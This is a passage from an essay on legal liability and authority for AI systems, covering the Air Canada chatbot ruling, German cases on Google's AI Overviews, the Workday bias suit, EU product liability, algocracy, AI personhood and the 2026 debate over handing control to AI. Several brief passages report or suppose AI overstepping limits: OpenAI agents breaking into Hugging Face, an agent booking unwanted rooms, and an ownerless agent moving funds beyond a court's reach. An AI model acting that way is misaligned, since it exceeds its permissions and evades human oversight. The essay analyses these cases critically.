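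A company that sells a dosing app plainly owes its users a duty of care. Breach is harder to prove, because a court looks at how the developer behaved and not just at how the app performed. The developer may have tested the app on 200,000 recorded meals and found a dangerous dose in only 20. An injured user's expert cannot search a neural network for a faulty line of code the way AECL eventually searched the Therac-25's program, and there may be no accepted standard for how much testing is enough.

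Suppose her expert does find that the developer lapsed by training the network on hardly anyone over 70. She must still show that a careful developer's app would not have suggested 14 units. Her best evidence might come from having the expert retrain the network ten times with enough older patients and give each version her readings from that evening. If seven of the ten suggest a safe dose, she can argue that the lapse probably caused her injury. If only four do, she will normally get nothing in a country such as England, where a civil claimant must show that her claim is more likely than not to be true.

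The experiment would require the training data, the training program and the app's record of that evening, all of which the developer holds. The developer may also have updated the app several times since. Even if a court orders the developer to hand everything over, retraining a large network ten times could cost more than the damages for a broken hip.

Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (England, 1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say how it had happened, but the judges thought that barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, so the owner had to explain. The teacher can't easily use this argument, because even a carefully built network sometimes gets a dose wrong. The developer might also argue that she should have noticed the unusual dose, much as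 Tesla blamed the driver in the Benavides case.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A claim is easier when a court can compare a system's output with something the company itself published. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The answer was that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, set out on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel.

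In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The "separate legal entity" phrase is the tribunal's description of an argument that the airline never explained, though later accounts often quote it as the airline's own words.

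The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Nobody explained why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was. The tribunal quickly inferred from the wrong answer that the company had been careless. That inference is reasonable when the answer contradicts a policy on the airline's own website. It would be less convincing for the insulin app, whose developer could not have listed the right dose for every situation. The ruling is also a small claims decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

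In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) generalizes from such cases, arguing that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, so it should also be liable if it uses software instead. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace careful employees with unreliable software that they could blame.

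### Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the links, an AI Overview described the company as known for dubious business practices, explained the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to such practices. The system had apparently confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

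The publisher complained by letter and email, and then through Google's online form. Three weeks after the first complaint, Google asked for more information. On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation (LG München I, 2026). This was an interim injunction, so the court did not award damages. German law also did not require it to find Google at fault.

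In Germany, a search engine that only lists other people's pages is normally not liable until someone has told it about an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to its AI overview because readers could see the links and check them. The judges disagreed because the overview had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They treated these claims as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

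The judges also pointed out that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the websites had not made the claims and Google would not have to act unless the violation was obvious. This resembles a responsibility gap, and the court closed it without asking whether anyone at Google could have foreseen the mistake. It was enough that Google could have compared the overview with its sources. In Sarid and Ben-Zvi's terms, the output was verifiable even if the system's workings were opaque.

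Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). German courts have not settled the question. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm reaching similar results under different laws, and expects the Federal Court of Justice to consider the matter in an appeal from Hamm. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took the opposite view in a trademark and unfair competition case. According to Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court thought that users understand AI summaries as drawing on other websites, and that the operator only provides the technical framework.

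The Munich view seems better where the system has invented something, because a reader who knows that a summary comes from other websites will assume that at least one of them made the claim. Some later victims may also have no other remedy. In August 2026 a German doctor learned that Google's AI Mode, a feature that writes longer answers, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. Google refused to act even after a lawyer's letter, and a court in Aachen then banned the false answers (Pfitzer 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*).

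Such errors are common enough to worry Google. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of AI Overviews and calculates that this comes to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The true number must be lower, because his calculation assumes that each of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches produces an overview. Most of the mistakes also harm nobody.

### Workday and the employers

Moffatt and the publisher both sued the company whose website carried the false statement. A rejected job applicant may not know whether to blame the employer or the firm that supplied its screening software. Derek Mobley sued the software firm, Workday, instead of the employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he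 applied.

American discrimination law mainly binds employers, but it also covers their agents. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent. If his account is right, employers had delegated part of their staff's job to Workday, which rejected some applicants and recommended others. An ordinary spreadsheet is not an agent, because the employer decides how to sort the names. Lin ruled only that the claim could go ahead, not that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

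The applicants can argue that the software has a disparate impact, which means that it disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended this. They then do not have to explain any single rejection. If the software recommended 300 of every 1,000 applicants under 40 but only 150 of every 1,000 equally qualified older applicants, that would be strong evidence even if nobody could inspect the model. The applicants do have to show that the software screened them, which is hard to discover from a rejection email.

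In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people over 40 join the age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the over-40 group and to refuse wider class actions that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that the disputed features came from two companies and that each customer sets them up differently. A hearing on the over-40 group is due on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

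Workday's defence is much like the one that failed for the credit agency SCHUFA in Europe. Applicants can pursue the vendor under the agent theory, but employers may still try to blame the software. Mills reports that, since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Software as a defective product

A person injured by an AI system would do better with a claim that doesn't require proof of carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took every care. Europe has had such a rule since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The new directive expressly includes software and treats anyone who develops it, or sells it under their own name, as its manufacturer.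 After a correction in May 2026, it applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. The developer of an insulin app therefore cannot escape liability simply by saying that the app learned to suggest high doses later. As long as the developer controls the app's updates, it is also liable for dangerous updates and for failing to supply those needed for safety. If the developer is outside the EU, an injured user can sue the importer or the developer's official representative in the EU.

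She must still prove that the app was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. The directive helps her in two ways. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the suggested dose and her hospital records, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court can protect trade secrets while doing so, and may require the developer to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand. It must also presume certain facts in her favour:

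| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer does not disclose the evidence as required | The app was defective |
| The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The app was defective |
| The app obviously malfunctioned in normal use, for instance by suggesting 140 units | The app was defective |
| The app was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
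| Proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A dose of 14 units is not obviously a malfunction, since she might need that much before a very large meal. If the developer discloses its records and complied with the safety rules, she will have to rely on the last row. Nobody can trace why the network suggested 14, which is a good example of excessive difficulty. Her expert could show that the app also suggests too much insulin for other people over 70, which would make a defect likely. If the court accepts that the app was defective, the causal link is easier to establish, because passing out is a typical result of too much insulin. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions, perhaps by showing that she had entered a meal she did not eat.

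The last presumption will help claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so having to show only that a defect is likely is a real improvement for claimants. Irish courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not, which may mean much the same as "likely".

Under strict liability, the teacher doesn't have to prove carelessness, but the court still has to decide how safe the app should have been, which is difficult when everyone expects a system to make some mistakes. The developer could argue that one dangerous dose in 10,000 is far better than patients manage on their own, so the app was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. The teacher would reply that people expect a medical app not to suggest a dose that makes them pass out.

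The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is what science could have discovered rather than what the company knew, so the defence does not automatically cover a network that nobody understands. Testing can reveal a dangerous dose even if it cannot explain it. It is less clear whether the defence covers an error that appears only with a very rare combination of readings. The directive allows countries to remove this defence for particular kinds of products if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

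### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It also covers financial losses that result from such damage, such as wages the teacher could not earn. It does not cover other financial losses. None of the claimants in the cases above could have used it, because Moffatt lost the difference between two fares, the publisher's reputation suffered, and Workday's applicants lost the chance of a job.

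If a bank wrongly rejects an application for a loan of 8,000 euros and the applicant has to pay 600 euros more in interest elsewhere, the directive does not entitle the applicant to recover the 600 euros. The applicant might have a claim under data protection, discrimination or contract law, but without the directive's presumptions. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company harmed by a faulty system cannot use it.

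AI agents that spend money create another problem, because they can cause a customer financial loss without injury. For example, an agent with access to a customer's bank account, asked to book a hotel room for four nights, might book four rooms that cannot be cancelled. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves.

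Schneier's principle that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it would not help this customer much, because the hotel can say that the customer deployed the agent and must pay for all four rooms. The rule protected Moffatt from a large company, but here it would make a private person pay for the mistakes of software they understand far less well than its developer does. A human agent who ignored the instructions might have to reimburse the customer, but an AI agent has no money of its own. A fairer rule would distinguish a business that uses an agent to deal with the public from someone who uses one to run errands.

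### The liability rules that Europe withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, alongside the new product rules, to cover some of these losses. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in many cases, would have presumed that the fault had influenced the system's output. For example, if a bank had failed to oversee its loan model as the law required, the applicant might not have had to prove that proper oversight would have changed the score. National law would still have decided whether the applicant could recover the extra interest.

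The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025.

A year later, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament about whether to bring such rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the 22 October debate. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in their house. Arba Kokalari, from the Swedish centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

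Europe already has strict liability for exploding chargers and will soon have it for dangerous software too, so the charger is not the best example. Van Sparrentak's demand that a new law also cover testing and development is more important. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company, and agents that a developer is still testing may not yet be a product on the market. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that such incidents have renewed the argument over who should be responsible for harm during tests.

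Kokalari's reply does not fully answer this concern. The AI Act mainly sets rules for companies to prevent harm and lets authorities fine them, which does not compensate anyone. The Munich judges noted that the parts of the Act already in force would at most have let the publisher complain to a regulator.

Britain has kept the older approach. Its Consumer Protection Act of 1987, which was based on the European rules of 1985, makes producers strictly liable for defective goods but does not clearly cover downloaded software. Because Britain has left the EU, it does not have to adopt the new directive. In 2025 the Law Commission, whose advice had earlier led Parliament to drop the safeguard on computer evidence, began a review of product liability. It planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026 on whether the 1987 Act suits digital products and AI. Under that Act, the teacher's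 claim would depend on whether an app counts as goods, and she could not rely on the new directive's presumptions.

### For and against strict liability

Cooper and colleagues' point that strict liability encourages care matters most when fault is hard to prove. Suppose the insulin app seriously injures 20 of its 100,000 users a year, at an average cost of 50,000 euros per injury. An extra safety check would cost 600,000 euros a year and prevent 15 of these injuries, which would otherwise cost 750,000 euros. A developer that must pay for every injury saves money by adding the check. If victims must instead prove negligence and only one in five can, the check reduces the developer's payouts by just 150,000 euros, so the developer has a financial reason to leave it out.

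In theory, negligence law could work equally well, because leaving out a check that costs less than the harm it prevents looks careless. But someone would have to know about the check and its cost, and show that it would have prevented the injury, which is far easier for the developer than for a patient. Strict liability also spreads the cost. If the developer paid for all 20 injuries, it could recover the million euros by charging each user 10 euros more a year.

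One objection is that the developer would pay for the harm the app does but receive no credit for the harm it prevents. If the app prevents 100 emergencies a year and causes 20, a cautious company might not sell it, which would leave patients worse off. This is less worrying when the users themselves benefit, since most of them would presumably pay another 10 euros for a safer life. It is more serious for products that mainly benefit people who don't pay for them. Courts should also ask for evidence that liability would hold back innovation. Google's lawyers told the Munich court that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search engines, but the judges said Google had not supported this claim.

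Insurance is a harder problem because all the app's users have the same software. A single bad update could give 5,000 people a dangerous dose on the same night and lead to claims of 250 million euros. Insurers could plan for independent mistakes, which would seriously injure about 20 people in most years, but they have little past experience for estimating how often a bad update would harm thousands at once. A small developer could go bankrupt before paying most of its victims. The directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to. The Commission must report by December 2030 on whether companies can get product liability insurance.

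Companies can also use contracts to shift losses to others. The directive forbids this where it applies, so the developer could not avoid paying the teacher by putting a disclaimer in the app's terms of use. For other losses, the terms may decide the case, subject to ordinary consumer law. Air Canada tried to rely on its own terms against Moffatt but never gave the tribunal a copy, and an airline that did so might have won. A bank that buys a loan model may have agreed to cap the developer's liability to it at a year's fees. If a court orders the bank to compensate thousands of applicants, the bank will bear nearly all the cost, although only the developer can retrain the model.

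## Whether a machine should hold authority, and whether it could answer for it: 2016 to November 2026

When a court makes a bank pay for its loan model's mistakes, it assumes that the bank may let a model decide about loans. Governments need a stronger justification for letting a model decide, because they can lock people up and take their property. Since 2016 philosophers have disputed whether a government may make decisions by methods its citizens cannot understand, even if it decides well. Lawyers have disputed whether the machine itself could pay for its mistakes. By November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing about how much authority people should ever give up to machines.

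### Danaher's argument against algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher used "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, to mean any system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so shape how officials and the public deal with each other. A benefits office would count if software had chosen the cases and arranged the files, even if a person signed every letter.

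Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, sets out the argument in six steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Algocracy involves algorithms.
2. Algorithms are opaque.
3. People cannot understand an opaque procedure or take an informed part in it.
4. A government's decisions are legitimate only if people can do both.
5. Opacity therefore undermines legitimacy.
6. So algocracy undermines legitimacy.

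None of these steps involves accuracy. Suppose a city uses a neural network to give out 500 council flats, and evictions fall by a third. A family still on the waiting list may be glad that evictions fell. But if nobody can say why other families came first, the family can't judge the reason or campaign against it.

Danaher took the fourth step from David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy who thinks that people must be able to understand the justification for any procedure that has power over them. Estlund had argued that experts do not have the right to rule just because they know best. Danaher considered several ways of keeping people involved, including giving them their own AI assistants, and doubted that any would be enough. But he did not call for a ban, and Chomanski thinks he does not fully endorse the argument.

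### How much citizens need to understand

The second step is too sweeping, since anyone with a calculator could follow Robodebt's income averaging. But Chomanski thinks a government can't call its decisions comprehensible just because people could in principle learn how its software works. He imagines a city whose charter requires a public consultation before any change in the law. The council invites everyone, then holds the meeting somewhere reachable only by helicopter. Learning to read code costs less than buying a helicopter, but many people don't have the time to do it.

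Most voters also have little reason to learn about these systems. If a voter would gain 10,000 dollars from a better benefits algorithm and has a one in a million chance of casting the deciding vote on it, studying the algorithm is worth one cent to her. Studying a bail or child protection system is worth even less if she never expects to deal with it. Chomanski cites an attempt to involve citizens in town planning through digital mapping tools, which failed to increase participation, probably for this reason. The people these systems judge are often poor, so those with the most at stake tend to have the least time and money to learn about them.

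If the fourth step were applied strictly, much of ordinary government would be illegitimate, since few people can follow the tax code or a central bank's forecasts. Chomanski prefers a weaker version. If people can't understand a decision or take an informed part in it, that is a reason to think it less legitimate, but other considerations may outweigh it. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use the system has to justify doing so.

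This revision seems fair, but the comparison leaves out an advantage of ordinary government. Tax lawyers and opposition politicians can read the tax code and challenge it on everyone else's behalf. Nobody can do this for a network that its own builders can't interpret, so Danaher's worry remains serious for such systems.

Perhaps voters only need to understand the choice to use the system. Sarid and Ben-Zvi suggest a law that expressly authorises inscrutable algorithms, which fits this reply. A parliament could debate the housing model's error rate, vote to use the model, and repeal the law if the model disappoints. This works only as long as repeal is realistic, and after ten years the city may have no housing officers left who know how to compare two families' needs.

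Human judgement can be opaque too. Chomanski asks readers to imagine standing trial before a queen who weighs all the evidence and explains her verdict clearly. A second, more realistic queen considers the same evidence, but irrelevant things also influence her. If she is unaware of these influences, her explanation will leave them out, and the defendant won't fully understand how she reached her verdict. Chomanski thinks governments have good reasons to use algorithmic advice despite the threat to legitimacy. If the advice would make verdicts depend less on irrelevant things, refusing it would harm defendants.

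### Correct decisions that still wrong someone

Susienka's 2026 article *Bearing the Moral Weight* raises an objection that better software could never meet. Susienka argues that when a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, that person deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates what it means for them. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. In Susienka's view, a judge who leaves the decision to a machine denies the defendant a basic form of respect, even if human experts would have decided the same way, and the judge's capacity for moral judgement also declines.

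Unlike Matthias's responsibility gap, which appears only when a machine does harm, Susienka's problem remains even when everything goes right. The medieval judges Whitman describes looked for ways to avoid the burden of judging, but Susienka thinks a judge owes it to the defendant to bear it.

But respect of this kind may mean accepting more harmful mistakes. Suppose a panel of doctors wrongly refuses treatment to 6 patients in every 100, and a machine wrongly refuses it to 2. Insisting on the panel would leave four more patients in every 100 wrongly untreated. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to decide which ones. If it is a right, patients could presumably waive it, so those who care most about accuracy could choose the machine.

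### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run, under which the most sophisticated ones could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Its other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

A legal person is anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits in its own name, as companies have done for centuries. It does not need a mind or a body. An electronic person might own 50,000 euros and pay its victims from that.

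In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission against the idea. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. A robot with the status of a human being would have human rights, such as a right to dignity and perhaps to pay. Company status would not fit either, because a company has people who represent and direct it. The Commission did not take up the suggestion, and in 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

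The point about companies may be weaker than it sounds. Shawn Bayern, an American legal scholar, has argued that some US laws let a limited liability company continue without human members, so software could in effect control it. Other scholars dispute this reading.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted in 2017 that lawmakers could make robots legal persons, but thought it would be a mistake. They feared that people would use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that no one could hold robots to account when they violated people's rights.

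Suppose a delivery firm registers each of its robots as a separate person and gives it 10,000 euros. One of them knocks down a cyclist, whose treatment and lost earnings come to 300,000 euros. The cyclist receives 10,000, while the firm keeps the money its robots have earned. (A Canadian tribunal rejected something similar when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer.)

Separate legal persons have left creditors unpaid before. In 1985 the International Tin Council, through which more than twenty governments supported the price of tin, ran out of money with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that the Council, not its member governments, owed the debts. The creditors eventually settled for part of what they were owed.

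Ordinary companies can leave victims unpaid too, but a fine on a company hurts its owners, who can replace its managers. A fine on a robot would hurt nobody unless the robot had owners and managers, and then it would be simpler to sue them directly. A legislature could protect the cyclist by requiring every delivery robot to carry a million euros of insurance. It could do this without making robots legal persons, since cars already need insurance and are not legal persons.

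Since 2022, the American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features such as rivers. These laws prevent people from using an AI's legal personhood to avoid liability, but they do not establish whom a victim can sue if an AI agent has no owner.

### Suing software as courts sue ships

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. Volunteers all over the world may have contributed to its code, so there is no obvious developer to sue either.

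The team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society assigns for practical reasons and can divide up as it likes. They do not ask whether an ownerless agent is conscious or rational. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to protect it, in keeping with the local Māori people's view of the river as an ancestor. An ownerless agent could have duties without a river's protections or a citizen's vote, which the team call "sanctionability without suffrage".

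The closest precedent is maritime law. A ship can do serious damage while its owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies, so courts allow claims against the ship itself. They can arrest it in harbour and sell it if no owner comes forward to pay. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would first need an identifier, such as a registered name or a cryptographic identity, so that the court could be sure it had the right one.

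This proposal is much narrower than the Parliament's, and it partly avoids the worry about liability shields because it mainly covers agents without an identifiable owner. It could still reward people for making themselves hard to identify. A sensible law would add the agent as a defendant without releasing from liability any person identified later.

The comparison with ships also has limits. Arresting a ship works largely because the owner wants it back and usually offers security for the claim to get it released. Nobody would do this for an ownerless agent. Even the English deodand took the object that had caused a death from someone who would miss it. Copies of a program can also run in several countries at once, unlike a ship, which is in one harbour at a time.

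A sanction could still do some good. Seizing the agent's money would compensate victims up to the amount it held, though an agent with $40,000 that caused $1 million in damage could repay only 4 cents on the dollar. Shutting it down would prevent further harm if the authorities found every copy, but they could do so without first recognizing it as a legal person.

Deterrence is less certain. If the developer built an agent to keep its balance high, the threat of a fine might change how it acts, but the agent might move the money out of the court's reach, which would protect the balance as well as obeying the law would. Sparrow pointed out, writing about robot weapons, that punishing a machine is pointless if it cannot suffer, so a sanction would do nothing for victims who want somebody punished.

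Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires an explanation, and AI models' explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong. A court could take an agent's money without learning why the agent had done harm. Leibo and colleagues could fairly answer that someone with unpaid hospital bills may care more about the money than the explanation.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Rama said that decisions on government contracts would pass to Diella step by step, and that this would make them free of corruption. The idea is appealing because software does not take bribes or have relatives to favour. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Albania's National Agency for Information Society first developed Diella as a chatbot,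 with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

Diella had the title of minister, but the president's decree made Rama legally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The opposition called the arrangement unconstitutional. The government responded with a video in parliament, in which Diella's avatar recited a speech saying that the constitution refers to duties and accountability but not to flesh and blood.

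Suppose a builder offers to resurface a road for 2 million euros and loses to a firm that asked for 2.3 million. Members of parliament can't usefully question Diella about the choice, and it would lose nothing if dismissed. They can question Rama, who is responsible under the decree, but he could reply that he deliberately stayed out of the decision. The people who set up the system and wrote the tender know more about how the choice was made. If they gave 30 points out of 100 for experience that only one firm in the region had, even software that scored the bids correctly would choose that firm.

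By September 2026 the agency that built Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had already called Diella a smokescreen for embezzling public money. The allegations are about people at the agency and do not show that Diella rigged anything. But they raise a problem for a plan to fight corruption by moving decisions from ministries to software, because people still have to run the software.

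Rama still stood by the project in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. A chatbot doesn't need to be a minister to help people use public services. It is harder to see how the ministerial title makes the state more accountable, since it gives parliament nobody new to question. *Albania's AI Turn* (Hasanaliaj, 2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the government's decisions, and formally the answer is Rama.

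### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Diella received a title but little clear power. In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry were discussing whether much more capable systems would, or should, receive real power. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it was much better than everyone dying.

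Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls such expectations the "silent consensus". In an October lecture at Harvard, he said that people in the industry hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He rejects the consensus, pointing out that AI has so far displaced far fewer workers than believers would have predicted from its capabilities. But he admitted that he could be wrong, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said that if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

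On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. They argue that once AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational and perhaps unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

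Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

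Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that a society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if an autocrat decided faster. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks in his post.

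Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view of using AI for such tasks was "mixed", according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). He thought automation could save many lives, but that society might have to slow or stop some uses to give people time to adapt to job losses. He also thought limits might be needed on how independently AI builds the next generation of AI.

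His rivals had taken a similar position on government. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a conference in November that gradually handing society's future to AI was also a "terrible idea". He thought the harder problem was preventing such a handover, whether accidental or deliberate, given the pressure on companies and what their competitors might do (Сизов, 2026, *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме*).

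Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was reacting to an Anthropic employee who announced having used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him criticising the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable. He wanted the industry to leave its default path and build technology that gives everyone more agency, but he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are.

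In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports Amodei's complaint that some rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans.

The line between governing and completing a task is clear when the task is developing a cancer drug, but not for much of what governments do. Software could assess a benefit claim from beginning to end, but the assessment is also an exercise of public power. A government could automate benefits, then tax audits, then bail, and each step might look sensible. Harari's latest warning, which Castro quotes, is that within twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. If he is right, a parliament could keep all its formal powers and still be unable to judge what it was approving,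 which is close to what Danaher feared in 2016.

On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). This objection is close to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's, and it doesn't depend on what AI systems are like inside. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. In his view, many of the ethical principles are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing.

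Microsoft had set out its own position in a draft code of conduct for its models in September. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

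A model that followed the code perfectly could still carry out a bad policy, as Robodebt did when it worked exactly as officials had set it up to. But if an official can stop a system at any time, it is fair to ask them why they let it continue.
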